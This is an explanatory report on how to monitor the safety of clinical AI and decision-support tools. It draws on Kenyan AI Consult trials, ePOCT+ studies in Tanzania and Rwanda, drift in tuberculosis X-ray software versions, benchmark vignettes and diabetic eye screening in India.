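Korom and colleagues looked for actual harm mainly in Penda's internal safety reports, which any member of staff can file. Staff filed 12 in ten weeks, seven about patients of officers who had the tool and five about other patients. That is roughly one report for every 3,300 visits, although physicians found a treatment error in about half of the visits they rated at these clinics. This is a small spontaneous reporting system, and it probably misses harm for the same reasons as larger ones do.

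The tool's advice created no new risk in these seven cases, but in three it failed to suggest something safer. Those three patients were a child with a misdiagnosed stomach ulcer, a woman in early pregnancy who received a medicine she should not have had, and a patient whose positive test for stomach bacteria the officer missed. Seven reports are too few to show that harmful advice is rare.

The reports also cast doubt on the claim that two patients died because clinicians ignored alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse. The officer treating this patient did not have the tool, so the red alerts existed only in the shadow-mode log. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult generated advice to recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen, but in those first weeks red alerts did not always appear on the screen and Penda was not yet recording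 whether officers acknowledged them, so it is not known whether the officer saw the advice.

### How often reviewers agree

These findings depend on physicians' opinions, and physicians often disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) had reviewers reassess the records of 50 patients who had died. The table compares their results with those of the Kenyan studies.

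| What reviewers judged | Study | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether newborn advice was correct under national protocols | Kuria and colleagues | 0.85 |
| Whether an adverse event had occurred | Klein and colleagues | 0.64 |
| Whether the event was potentially preventable | Klein and colleagues | 0.32 |
| Whether the officer had made an error in tests | Korom and colleagues | 0.29 |
| In history-taking | Korom and colleagues | 0.26 |
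| In diagnosis | Korom and colleagues | 0.23 |
| In treatment | Korom and colleagues | 0.22 |

The newborn specialists compared the advice with a written protocol, and their version of kappa counts near agreement as partial agreement. Penda's panel had to decide whether a colleague's judgement was good enough, which is much more subjective. Since the panel found treatment errors in about half the visits, two physicians answering at random would agree about 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.22 means they agreed about 61% of the time.

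Random disagreement among the physicians doesn't invalidate the comparison between officers with and without AI Consult. The physicians did not know who had the tool, so their disagreement would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. Disagreement is a bigger problem when somebody has to act on a single case, because another reviewer might well reach the opposite verdict.

A single reviewer can also distort a count of rare events. In the safety review, one doctor raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Each doctor read between 60 and 120 records, so this one raised 27% of the major concerns after reading at most about 8% of the sample. The doctor may have been unusually strict, unusually observant or unlucky with the batch. Without this reviewer's records, the rate of major concerns would be about 2% instead of 2.5%, which doesn't change the overall finding much. But if a ministry employed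 only two or three reviewers, replacing one could double its measured rate of harmful advice. It would be sensible to have a second physician read every record that the first one flags, even though this takes more physician time.

Korom and colleagues also had two of OpenAI's models rate the visits. The models' ratings matched the physicians' slightly more often than the physicians' ratings matched each other. That agreement and their low cost make the models appealing as reviewers, but GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because officers with the tool had learned to write notes that suit a language model.

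### What the notes leave out

Record review can find bad advice and show whether it reached the final note, but it cannot recover a fact that nobody wrote down. For example, if the officer in Nairobi mistyped the two-year-old's breathing rate, even a careful reviewer would approve of both the paracetamol and the green tick.

In the Kano study, physicians who reviewed health workers' plans on paper saw more improvement from a language model than physicians who had examined the patients. The health workers wrote a plan for each patient, then revised it with the model's help. Academic physicians reviewed both plans for 59 patients, selected because the treating physician had seen serious problems in the first plan or a large change between the two. They found errors in 63% of the first plans and 48% of the revised ones. For the same patients, the treating physicians found errors in 93% and 90%,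 a difference that could easily be due to chance. The treating physicians also saw almost no improvement in the larger group of 450 patients.

Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended additional care. Abaluck and colleagues cannot tell whether the academics, who had more training, were right to value this care, or whether the treating physicians knew that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. A regulator that had only the academics' review of the records would have thought the tool considerably more useful than the treating physicians did.

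Missing facts also make the advice worse. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions for laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's choices. The model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's, so better notes would solve only part of the problem.

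Even an accurate final note may not describe the care the patient received. Some of Penda's officers used to write up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. An officer who then corrected a prescription in response to AI Consult would have improved the record but not necessarily the treatment. Penda has since coached officers to write their notes during the visit.

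The largest gap in the evidence is what happened to patients after their visits. Penda's quality team checked later records and incident reports for the patients in the safety review who had received potentially harmful advice, and found no adverse outcomes. But a patient who later went to a different hospital might appear in neither source. In the later comparison, Penda telephoned patients eight days after the visit and reached about 39% of them. Among those reached, 3.8% of patients whose officer had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose officer did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

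Patients' behaviour can also be misleading about the quality of their care. Patients who received medicines that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care outside Penda than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the medicines they wanted.

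## What does following up patients find, and how many are needed?

In the randomised trial of AI Consult 2.0, a research assistant would have telephoned the mother of the feverish two-year-old three days after the clinic visit, about a day after she took the child to hospital. The assistant would not have known whether the clinical officer had the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues set out to measure the benefit of AI Consult, but their trial was also, in effect, a twelve-week surveillance system. They randomly assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Assistants contacted patients on days 3 and 14, and tried again every day if they could not reach them. Only 90 patients, or about 1%, were lost to follow-up, whereas Penda had reached about 39% of patients in its earlier rollout.

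Persistence explains part of this success, but the trial excluded people who were unwilling or unable to take follow-up calls. It also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, whom bad advice may harm most.

The researchers counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two of the expert panel's six physicians independently judged each case from a summary that did not reveal the patient's group. If they still disagreed after discussion, a third decided. The case of the child with pneumonia would probably have counted as a failure, regardless of what the officer's screen had shown.

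### Treatment failures

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents about five failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more.

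This imprecision arose mainly because they designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic for a tool that officers are free to ignore. They attribute it partly to a lower event rate than they had expected, but the failure rate in the control group was 2%, as they had planned for.

### Why adjustment reversed the result

Before adjustment, the tool looks slightly harmful, with odds of failure about 8% higher than in the control group. After adjustment, it looks helpful. Chance could explain both differences, but anyone monitoring safety would want to know why adjustment reverses the result.

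Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the uneven split of each clinic's patients between the two groups may be the reason. They assigned officers, not patients, to the groups, and officers differ in where they work and how many people they see. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool but only 8.6% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% of the group with the tool and 13% of the control group. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to come back or go to hospital for reasons unrelated to AI Consult, the simple comparison would make the tool look worse than it is.

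Two invented clinics show how this works.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with many failures | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 16 of 1,600 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 48 of 2,000 (2.4%) | 36 of 2,000 (1.8%) |

In each clinic, failures are a fifth less common with the tool. In the combined figures they are a third more common, because half of the patients seen with the tool attended the clinic with a high failure rate, compared with a fifth of those seen without it. The trial's statistical model adjusts for this by giving each clinic and officer a separate baseline rate and estimating the tool's effect relative to that baseline.

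The adjusted result is therefore probably the better one. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it sounds because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. A ministry monitoring a tool this way could avoid much of the problem by drawing lots separately within each clinic, as Penda did in its earlier rollout.

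### Thirty-three serious events

The researchers recorded 33 serious adverse events, of which 27 were hospitalisations and six were deaths. A study physician reviewed each case with the principal investigator. The expert panel then decided on the cause and attributed none of the events to AI Consult.

However, about half of these events could not have been caused by the tool, because the patient's officer did not have it. In the main analysis, 31 patients were hospitalised or died, 17 in the control group and 14 in the group with the tool. The other two events may have happened to patients outside the main analysis, or to someone already counted. The finding that the tool caused no serious event therefore rests on about 14 cases.

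It also depends on the panel's ability to recognise such an event. The researchers hid the tool's advice from the physicians when they classified treatment failures. This keeps the comparison between groups fair, but a physician can't decide whether a green tick delayed treatment without knowing that the tool showed one.

The assistants lost 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the control group, and these few patients could also matter. Agweyu and colleagues give no reason for the difference. If one in ten of the lost patients went to hospital or died, the totals would be about 20 in each group instead of 14 and 17. One in ten is a pessimistic guess, but missing patients can easily change a comparison that depends on so few events.

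After the 48-hour report of each serious event, the investigators sent a fuller account within five working days. The safety board also held an early review after the first 1,000 patients. At the rate seen in the trial, the board would have had about three serious events to consider. That many could reveal a gross fault, such as a recommendation for ten times the right dose, but would give almost no evidence of whether hospitalisations are becoming more common.

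### A thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, and was neutral about 40. It rated the advice as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31 cases and plainly so in 11, which together make up 4.2% of the alerts.

This result may not be an improvement on the 7.8% in the record review of the first version, because that review covered long responses of every kind and this one covered only red alerts. A red alert at least gives the officer a reason to stop and think. The panel's review did not measure how often a green tick was wrong.

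Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' decision was justified in only 284 cases. Even if every decision to follow the advice fully was a mistake, which is very unlikely, officers would still have wrongly disregarded at least part of the advice in 521 cases. Ignored advice therefore seems to have been a much more common problem than dangerous advice.

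### A possible signal about diabetes

Agweyu and colleagues also checked how officers managed specific conditions and saw no clear differences for antibiotics, malaria drugs, high blood pressure or malnutrition. But officers with AI Consult classified fewer people as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50%, compared with 54% in the control group; adjusted odds ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98).

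A monitoring team would have to decide whether this was a sign of missed patients. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool helped officers recognise that some people already had diabetes, so those people no longer counted as merely at risk. But 32 patients with the tool and 33 without it had a diagnosis of diabetes, which gives this explanation little support, although these numbers may leave out people with a long-standing diagnosis. Chance is another plausible explanation, because the researchers made about a dozen such comparisons and did not adjust for how many they made.

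The sensible response would be to check the same measure in later data. In routine use, a clinic network could do this cheaply from its electronic records, without telephoning anyone.

### A configuration error

A configuration error in the electronic record gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult. Staff found and corrected it promptly. It caused 45 protocol violations (about 0.4% of recruited patients), too few to affect the results.

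The same mistake could do more damage in routine use, where it may be nobody's job to check who has the tool. A faulty setting could switch the tool on for officers without training or off for a whole clinic. A regulator that relied on the official list of users would then calculate rates from the wrong denominator.

The two groups could also mix because officers in the same clinic talk to each other and some patients saw officers from both groups. The researchers excluded 306 such patients. Agweyu and colleagues point out that any remaining mixing would tend to make the groups look alike. This lowers the risk of overstating a tool's benefits, but in a safety study it makes a harmful tool look harmless.

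### "Safe" in the abstract

Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe in the abstract of their trial report, but in the discussion they write that the trial was too small to detect rare severe events, and that the absence of a difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence". They had not decided in advance how much extra harm would be acceptable, so the trial had no standard for judging the tool safe.

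Both statements are defensible if "safe" means only that nobody found a problem. But many people will read only the abstract or the news. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, also calls the tool safe and reports "no evidence of harm", though it adds that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on hospitalisation or death. A regulator with no staff to read the full paper could easily conclude that the tool has been shown to be safe.

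The adjusted odds ratio for hospitalisation or death was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94), so the tool might prevent most of these events or nearly double them.

### What no events can rule out

When researchers follow n patients and none has a particular event, they can use the "rule of three" to estimate how common the event might still be. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none is about 3 ÷ n.

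The panel attributed no serious event to AI Consult among 4,693 patients, so the upper limit is:

3 ÷ 4,693 = 0.00064, or about 6 per 10,000

At that rate, about 23 patients would have suffered serious harm from the 36,670 consultations with the tool's first version that Agweyu and colleagues reported in their record review. The trial cannot exclude harm on that scale, though it doesn't show that the tool harms anyone. To rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000, researchers would have to follow about 30,000 patients and find no cases.

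The rule assumes that patients are independent, that follow-up is complete, and that future patients and software resemble those in the trial. Patients who see the same officer are not fully independent. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this when planning the trial by using a "design effect" of 1.5, which means that 1,500 patients provide only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The same allowance here raises the limit from 23 patients to about 35.

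The most doubtful assumption is that the panel would recognise every harm the tool caused. If it missed some, only the comparison between the groups could reveal them, and that comparison is much less precise. The odds ratio's upper limit of 1.94 corresponds to about 34 extra hospitalisations or deaths per 10,000 patients, or 125 in 36,670 consultations.

### How many patients a comparison needs

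Suppose a tool raised the risk of hospitalisation or death by a quarter. In the control group the risk was 17 in 4,654, or 0.37%, so it would rise to 0.46%. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the tool. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The study needs about 77,000 patients in each group if the groups are equal in size and nobody is lost to follow-up. The last column allows for a design effect of 1.5.

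| Rise in hospitalisation or death | Patients per group if independent | Patients per group with a design effect of 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 0.37% to 0.46% (a quarter more) | 77,000 | 115,500 |
| To 0.55% (half as much again) | 21,400 | 32,100 |
| To 0.73% (double) | 6,400 | 9,600 |
| To 1.10% (triple) | 2,100 | 3,200 |

With about 4,700 patients in each group, the AI Consult trial could reliably have detected a rise in risk only if it reached about two and a half times the normal level. At the trial's rates, even a rise of a quarter would mean about 33 extra hospitalisations or deaths in 36,670 consultations.

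The researchers reached a similar conclusion. Agweyu and colleagues report that after the safety board's first meeting, PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, hired two independent academics to calculate how many patients a trial of serious events would need. The answer was more than 100,000, and the team decided not to extend the trial. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the senior author Bilal Mateen puts the number at about 139,000.

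These totals are lower than the 231,000 patients that the table implies for both groups together, probably because the academics were looking for a reduction in serious events, which takes fewer patients to detect than an increase of the same size. For a 25% reduction, the formula gives about 60,000 independent patients per group, or 120,000 in all.

### Why more patients may not be enough

Penda's clinics handle about 78,000 consultations in three months, so 231,000 would take them roughly nine months. But following every patient for that long would not solve the problem, because there are only about 100 officers.

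The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how similar outcomes are among one officer's patients. The trial's plan assumed about 90 patients per officer, so a design effect of 1.5 implies a ρ of about 0.0056. If each officer saw thousands of patients, the design effect would be many times larger. Keeping it at 1.5 would require nearly 1,300 officers in each group.

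The similarity may be much lower for hospitalisation and death than for treatment failure. But even if ρ were only 0.001, 52 officers could provide no more information than 52,000 independent patients, however many people they treated, which is well short of the 77,000 needed. A single clinic network therefore can't detect a modest rise in serious harm by comparing its officers with one another. It would need to pool its data with other networks or use a different design.

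A study could follow fewer patients if it chose those who are more likely to become seriously ill, such as young babies. If the normal risk were ten times as high, it would need about 7,400 independent patients per group instead of 77,000. The results would be less informative about other patients, but a wrong green tick is most dangerous for those at high risk.

Even a very large study would miss some harms and benefits, because they take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, until a yellow alert drew her attention to his fast heart rate. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had missed it, the boy's cold might well have cleared up within two weeks, and his treatment would have counted as a success in the trial.

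### ePOCT+ in Tanzania

ePOCT+ is a decision support tool for health workers treating children. It runs on a tablet and follows fixed rules instead of using a language model, so the same answers always lead to the same advice. Its developers supply it with a few simple tests, including one for inflammation and one for oxygen in the blood. An earlier version did well in *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests*, a trial of 3,739 feverish children in Dar es Salaam, where severe adverse events were 58% less common than with an older algorithm.

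*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger trial in 40 Tanzanian health facilities. Half of the facilities, chosen at random, used ePOCT+, and the trial covered 44,306 consultations over 11 months. Research assistants who did not know which group the child was in telephoned the family about a week later. If the family had no phone or did not answer after five attempts, an assistant visited the home. Even so, they could not follow up about 15% of the children.

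The tool cut antibiotic prescribing from 70% of consultations to 23%. The danger was that some children who needed antibiotics would no longer get them. Tan and colleagues therefore decided in advance that they would accept the tool only if the risk of "clinical failure" was clearly less than 1.3 times the usual risk. Clinical failure meant that the parents reported the child was neither cured nor better, or had gone to hospital unexpectedly.

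| Outcome by day 7 | With ePOCT+ (14,396 children) | Usual care (14,363 children) | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical failure | 532 | 543 | 0.97 (0.85 to 1.10) |
| Any hospitalisation | 145 | 130 | 1.43 (1.00 to 2.05) |
| Later hospitalisation without referral | 57 | 50 | 1.14 (0.77 to 1.69) |
| Death | 9 | 11 | 0.66 (0.24 to 1.84) |

ePOCT+ passed the test for clinical failure easily. For the rarer outcomes the intervals are much wider, and the data on deaths are compatible with anything from a large reduction to an increase of more than 80%. The possible rise in hospitalisation is hard to interpret. Health workers with the tool also referred more children to hospital, which could mean that they were better at recognising serious illness.

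The table includes only children whose health worker completed the visit in the study software. This excludes about a quarter of the children in ePOCT+ facilities. Including them would have made the groups more alike and the tool more likely to pass. Selecting children this way weakens the protection of random allocation, but the result was the same when Tan and colleagues included everyone they had followed up.

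The AI Consult trial would also have met a limit of 1.3 for treatment failure, since the upper end of its adjusted interval was 1.08. Without adjustment, the upper end is about 1.43, which would have exceeded the limit. This is a good reason to agree on the limit and the method of analysis before anyone sees the results.

### A larger trial with an unexpected rise

Even a very large trial can be inconclusive. In *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues (2025) followed 157,677 young children at 172 facilities in India and Tanzania. Some facilities received pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, and some in Tanzania also received a decision support algorithm. Assistants contacted the families after 7 and 28 days and lost track of only 3% to 6% of the children in each group.

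The researchers had expected 1.1% of children to have a severe complication, meaning death, delayed hospitalisation or hospitalisation without a referral. Among control children aged 2 to 59 months, the rate was about 0.1%. In facilities with oximeters alone, it was about 0.3%. After adjustment, that group had roughly one more complication per 1,000 children than the control group (95% confidence interval 0 to 2). The estimated difference from the control group was similar where health workers also had the algorithm, but it could be due to chance.

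Beynon and colleagues suggest three ways the tools could have done harm. Health workers may have recognised more severe illness and given children a single dose of medicine before referring them to hospital, but the children never arrived and missed the rest of their treatment. The devices may have distracted staff or caused delays, though the researchers think this unlikely. Or a normal oxygen reading may have reassured health workers about a child with other signs of severe illness, as a green tick might.

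The rise may also have come from how the researchers counted complications. They classified a hospitalisation as a complication if they found no record of a referral. Health workers with the new tools referred more children, so more of their referrals may have gone unrecorded. The facilities with oximeters may have had sicker patients from the start, too.

Problems outside the clinic could have hidden a benefit. Health workers with both tools referred 46 children aged 2 to 59 months who had dangerously low oxygen, but only nine are known to have gone to a hospital. A tool that gives excellent advice can still save few lives if families can't afford the journey or the hospital has no oxygen.

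### A warning in Rwanda

In Rwanda, researchers saw a possible rise in serious outcomes with ePOCT+ (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*). They divided 32 health centres into two groups by location rather than at random. One group used the tool from the start, and the other began five months later.

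During the first five months, 43 of 6,520 children (0.66%) treated with ePOCT+ died or went to hospital later without a referral, compared with 25 of 6,932 (0.36%) in the other centres. The adjusted risk was 1.88 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.15). Almost all of these events were hospitalisations. When the second group of centres adopted the tool, their rate rose from 0.36% to 0.58%, but the increase was not statistically significant (1.64 times, 0.94 to 2.85).

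Kulinkina and colleagues take the lack of a significant change as a sign that the children in the first group were sicker to begin with. This may be right, as that group also had more severe diagnoses, although the tool itself could have led health workers to make more such diagnoses. But an estimate of 1.64 is not evidence of no difference. Both comparisons point towards more serious events, and the second is less affected by differences between the centres. However, they share a control period, so an unusually low number of hospitalisations in those months would have made the tool look worse in both. Random assignment would have made it much easier to tell whether the tool led to more serious events.

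The researchers also lost about 30% of the children to follow-up. They had asked community health workers to visit families who did not answer the phone, which is probably the cheapest way to reach people in rural areas. But these workers reported far fewer clinical failures than the telephone interviewers, and Kulinkina and colleagues considered the data from the visits too unreliable to use.

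## How can a change in the software's performance be noticed?

A trial tests one version of a tool, and by the time the results come out, clinics may be using another. Penda built AI Consult on GPT-4o, and much stronger models are now available. In July 2025, Korom and colleagues already named three better models that had come out too late for their study. The error rates in the Kenyan studies therefore describe the version tested, not the ones a clinic could install today.

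A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but switching to it can still cause problems because Penda tuned the tool's instructions and thresholds to the old one. Performance can also change while the model stays the same. During the first month of the 2025 rollout, Penda revised the instructions so that the tool would stop asking for tests the clinics did not offer. A malaria season or a new clinic brings different patients, and officers who have used the tool for a while write different notes. AI Consult's responses also slowed down as more officers used it at the same time, and engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

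A clinic network can look for changes in the software's performance by re-running a fixed set of cases after each update, monitoring its inputs and outputs, having physicians re-read a random sample of records, or having another AI model score them. A single update can change performance considerably, as it has in software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

### How a tuberculosis threshold is set

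The software gives each X-ray a score, often from 0 to 100, for how strongly it suggests tuberculosis. The screening programme chooses a threshold, and people who score above it give sputum for a laboratory test. A lower threshold finds more cases but requires more tests. WHO advises against using the same threshold everywhere, according to *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, a South African comparison of 12 products. The choice affects many people. Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes* reports that by late 2024 one South African programme with AI-assisted X-rays had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics.

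In Manila, Médecins Sans Frontières set its threshold score for referring people to laboratory testing largely by what the laboratory could handle, as Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) describe in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*. The team screened up to 87 people a day, but the laboratory could test only about 30 of them, or 35%. Before the software was introduced, radiologists had also referred about 35% of people (224 of 641). The team ran those 641 X-rays through version 7 of the Dutch software CAD4TB and ranked the scores. The 224th highest score was 27, and the team set its initial threshold slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

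Two weeks later the software was referring 37.5% of people, and the team raised the threshold to 28. It based that decision on only 88 people, which is enough to see that a laboratory is getting too busy but far too few to judge accuracy. After eight months the team compared scores with laboratory results and raised the threshold to 32. It calculated that this threshold would have avoided 402 tests and missed 7 of 340 known cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%.

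The share of screened people found to have tuberculosis then fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. Seven missed cases in 340 would explain only about a seventh of that fall. The rest may be due to chance, or the truck may have visited neighbourhoods with less tuberculosis. Someone tracking only the number of cases found could easily have blamed the software.

### The same threshold in a new version

Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran the X-rays of 9,912 people from rural South Africa through three successive versions of CAD4TB. The versions were about equally good at separating people with tuberculosis from people without it, but they used the scoring scale very differently.

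| | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median score | 28 | 35 | 11 |
| People sent for a sputum test at a threshold of 40 | 27.0% | 45.9% | 10.3% |
| Known cases missed at a threshold of 40 | 20.2% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Threshold that comes closest to the radiologist's detection rate | 40 | 47 | 20 |

A programme that had chosen a threshold of 40 for version 5 and kept it after installing version 7 would have missed 33 of the 99 known cases instead of 20. The most visible sign would have been less laboratory work, which the staff might well have welcomed.

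A new software version can also send too many people for testing if the threshold isn't adjusted. In Viet Nam, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a South Korean product in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*. With the old threshold, the new version found 17 more cases among 2,708 people but sent 570 more people for testing, an increase of 36%. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.217 to 0.480, on a scale of 0 to 1, the results were close to those of the old version.

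An update that makes the software more accurate overall can still lead to more missed cases. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) found that version 7 of CAD4TB was much more accurate overall than version 6 in Bangladesh. But at a threshold of 60, the new version found 88% of cases and the old one 92%. Fehr and colleagues did not see the overall improvement in South Africa. A rival product, qXR, needed almost no adjustment after its update.

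Programmes can't tell in advance which kind of update they are getting, because developers treat the details as trade secrets. Fehr and colleagues want regulators to make developers disclose what has changed. In the review *Beyond overall accuracy*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) recommend that programmes lock the version they have validated, run a new one alongside it before switching, reset the threshold and keep a way to return to the old version.

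### Re-running the same cases

The researchers could compare versions because they had kept old X-rays together with the laboratory results. A tool that comments on clinical notes needs a similar collection of cases, and Kenya now has one that could serve as a starting point. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) is based on short case descriptions that 145 nurses in three counties wrote from their own work. Five language models and 51 Kenyan doctors answered 507 of these cases, drawn at random from 12 areas of care, including newborns, emergencies and mental health. Six experienced family physicians rated the answers without being told whether a doctor or a model had written them.

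| Rating from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) | Doctors | Range for the five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Leaving out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Limited severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| No irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The comparison with doctors was not quite fair. The researchers asked the doctors to advise a nurse, and the typical answer was 100 words long. They told the models to act as a professor of primary healthcare, and the models typically wrote between 377 and 1,015 words. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. But how the doctors did matters little for monitoring, which compares a tool's new version with its old one.

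Running all 507 cases cost between $4 and $9 per model for the three models with itemised costs, so a clinic network could do it after every update. Having physicians rate the answers is more expensive, and the physicians often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.55 depending on the question and who had written the answer. If a new version of the model scored slightly lower, it would be hard to know whether the advice or the rating had changed.

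It would be more practical to decide beforehand what a safe response to each case must include. The nurses' questions would have to be rewritten as the kind of notes AI Consult receives. The note about the feverish two-year-old taking 52 breaths a minute would make a good case, and a version that showed green for it would fail. The set should also contain plenty of visits where green is correct, because otherwise a version that always showed red would pass. Each case needs to be run several times, because a language model can answer the same note differently.

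The benchmark's data are public, which helps regulators with little money but also lets developers train new models on them. A network or regulator should therefore keep some test cases private. Even then, no fixed set of cases can reveal a slow connection, a new kind of patient or an officer who has stopped reading the alerts.

Clinics can avoid surprise updates by using a model they run themselves. Two of the five models in the benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and keep a particular version. Mwaniki and colleagues point out that MedGemma may run on modest local hardware. The network would then have to decide for itself when to replace the model.

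### Watching inputs and alerts

Some warning signs are visible before anyone knows whether a diagnosis was right. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing each week's inputs and outputs with those from when the tool was installed. Outputs are compared using a divergence score, which is zero if the pattern of results is unchanged and rises as the pattern changes. In the paper's example, a software update affected images from one scanner in week 6, and the score crossed its limit in week 7. Staff paused the tool and fixed the way the images were prepared, and the score was back to normal by week 10.

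At Penda, the equivalent would be the share of notes without a breathing rate and the share of visits with each colour. The network already records the notes and colours, for more than 8,000 model responses a day. Its main measure is the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response on any part was red. When the rollout began, the rate was 35–40% whether or not officers could see the alerts. It later fell to 20% among officers who could see them and stayed at about 40% among those who could not.

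Comparison with the officers whose alerts were hidden makes these numbers much easier to interpret. If the model had become more lenient or the patients healthier, red alerts would have become less common in both groups. The rate fell in only one group, so the officers in that group must have changed what they did or wrote. Without a comparison group, Penda could not have known whether the officers had become more careful or the model more lenient.

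Penda also showed officers their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked. This probably encouraged some of them to take alerts seriously, but it makes the rate a worse measure of safety, because an officer can also turn a red alert green by adding a sentence to the note. Thumbs-down ratings are another indicator that is easy to collect. They made up about 13% of ratings in the first two weeks, while Penda was still changing the instructions, and 4–7% each week after that. A sudden return to 13% would be worth investigating, even though officers' ratings miss most bad advice.

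### Eye screening in India

Alert rates can stay steady while a tool gets worse, so somebody also has to check its answers. The best published example of such checking in a poorer country involves software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Aravind Eye Hospitals, working with Google and its sister company Verily, has used it to screen more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu.

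About once a quarter, the monitoring team drew roughly 400 images at random from all the sites using the program. Three American ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 graded each image. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for Aravind, which cover 4,537 patients at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023.

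| Finding | Severe or proliferative disease | Any sight-threatening disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with it, according to the specialists | 146 | 398 |
| Sensitivity (share of cases the program graded correctly) | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| Specificity (share of other patients it correctly cleared) | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Patients with it who got no referral | 0% | 3.7% |

The program rated four of the severe cases as moderate, but those patients would still have seen a specialist because moderate disease also leads to a referral. It rejected 21% of the photographs for poor quality, while the specialists rejected 13%. Among people over 60, about a third of the photographs were unusable. Patients with unusable photographs were also referred, which is safe but fills up the clinics.

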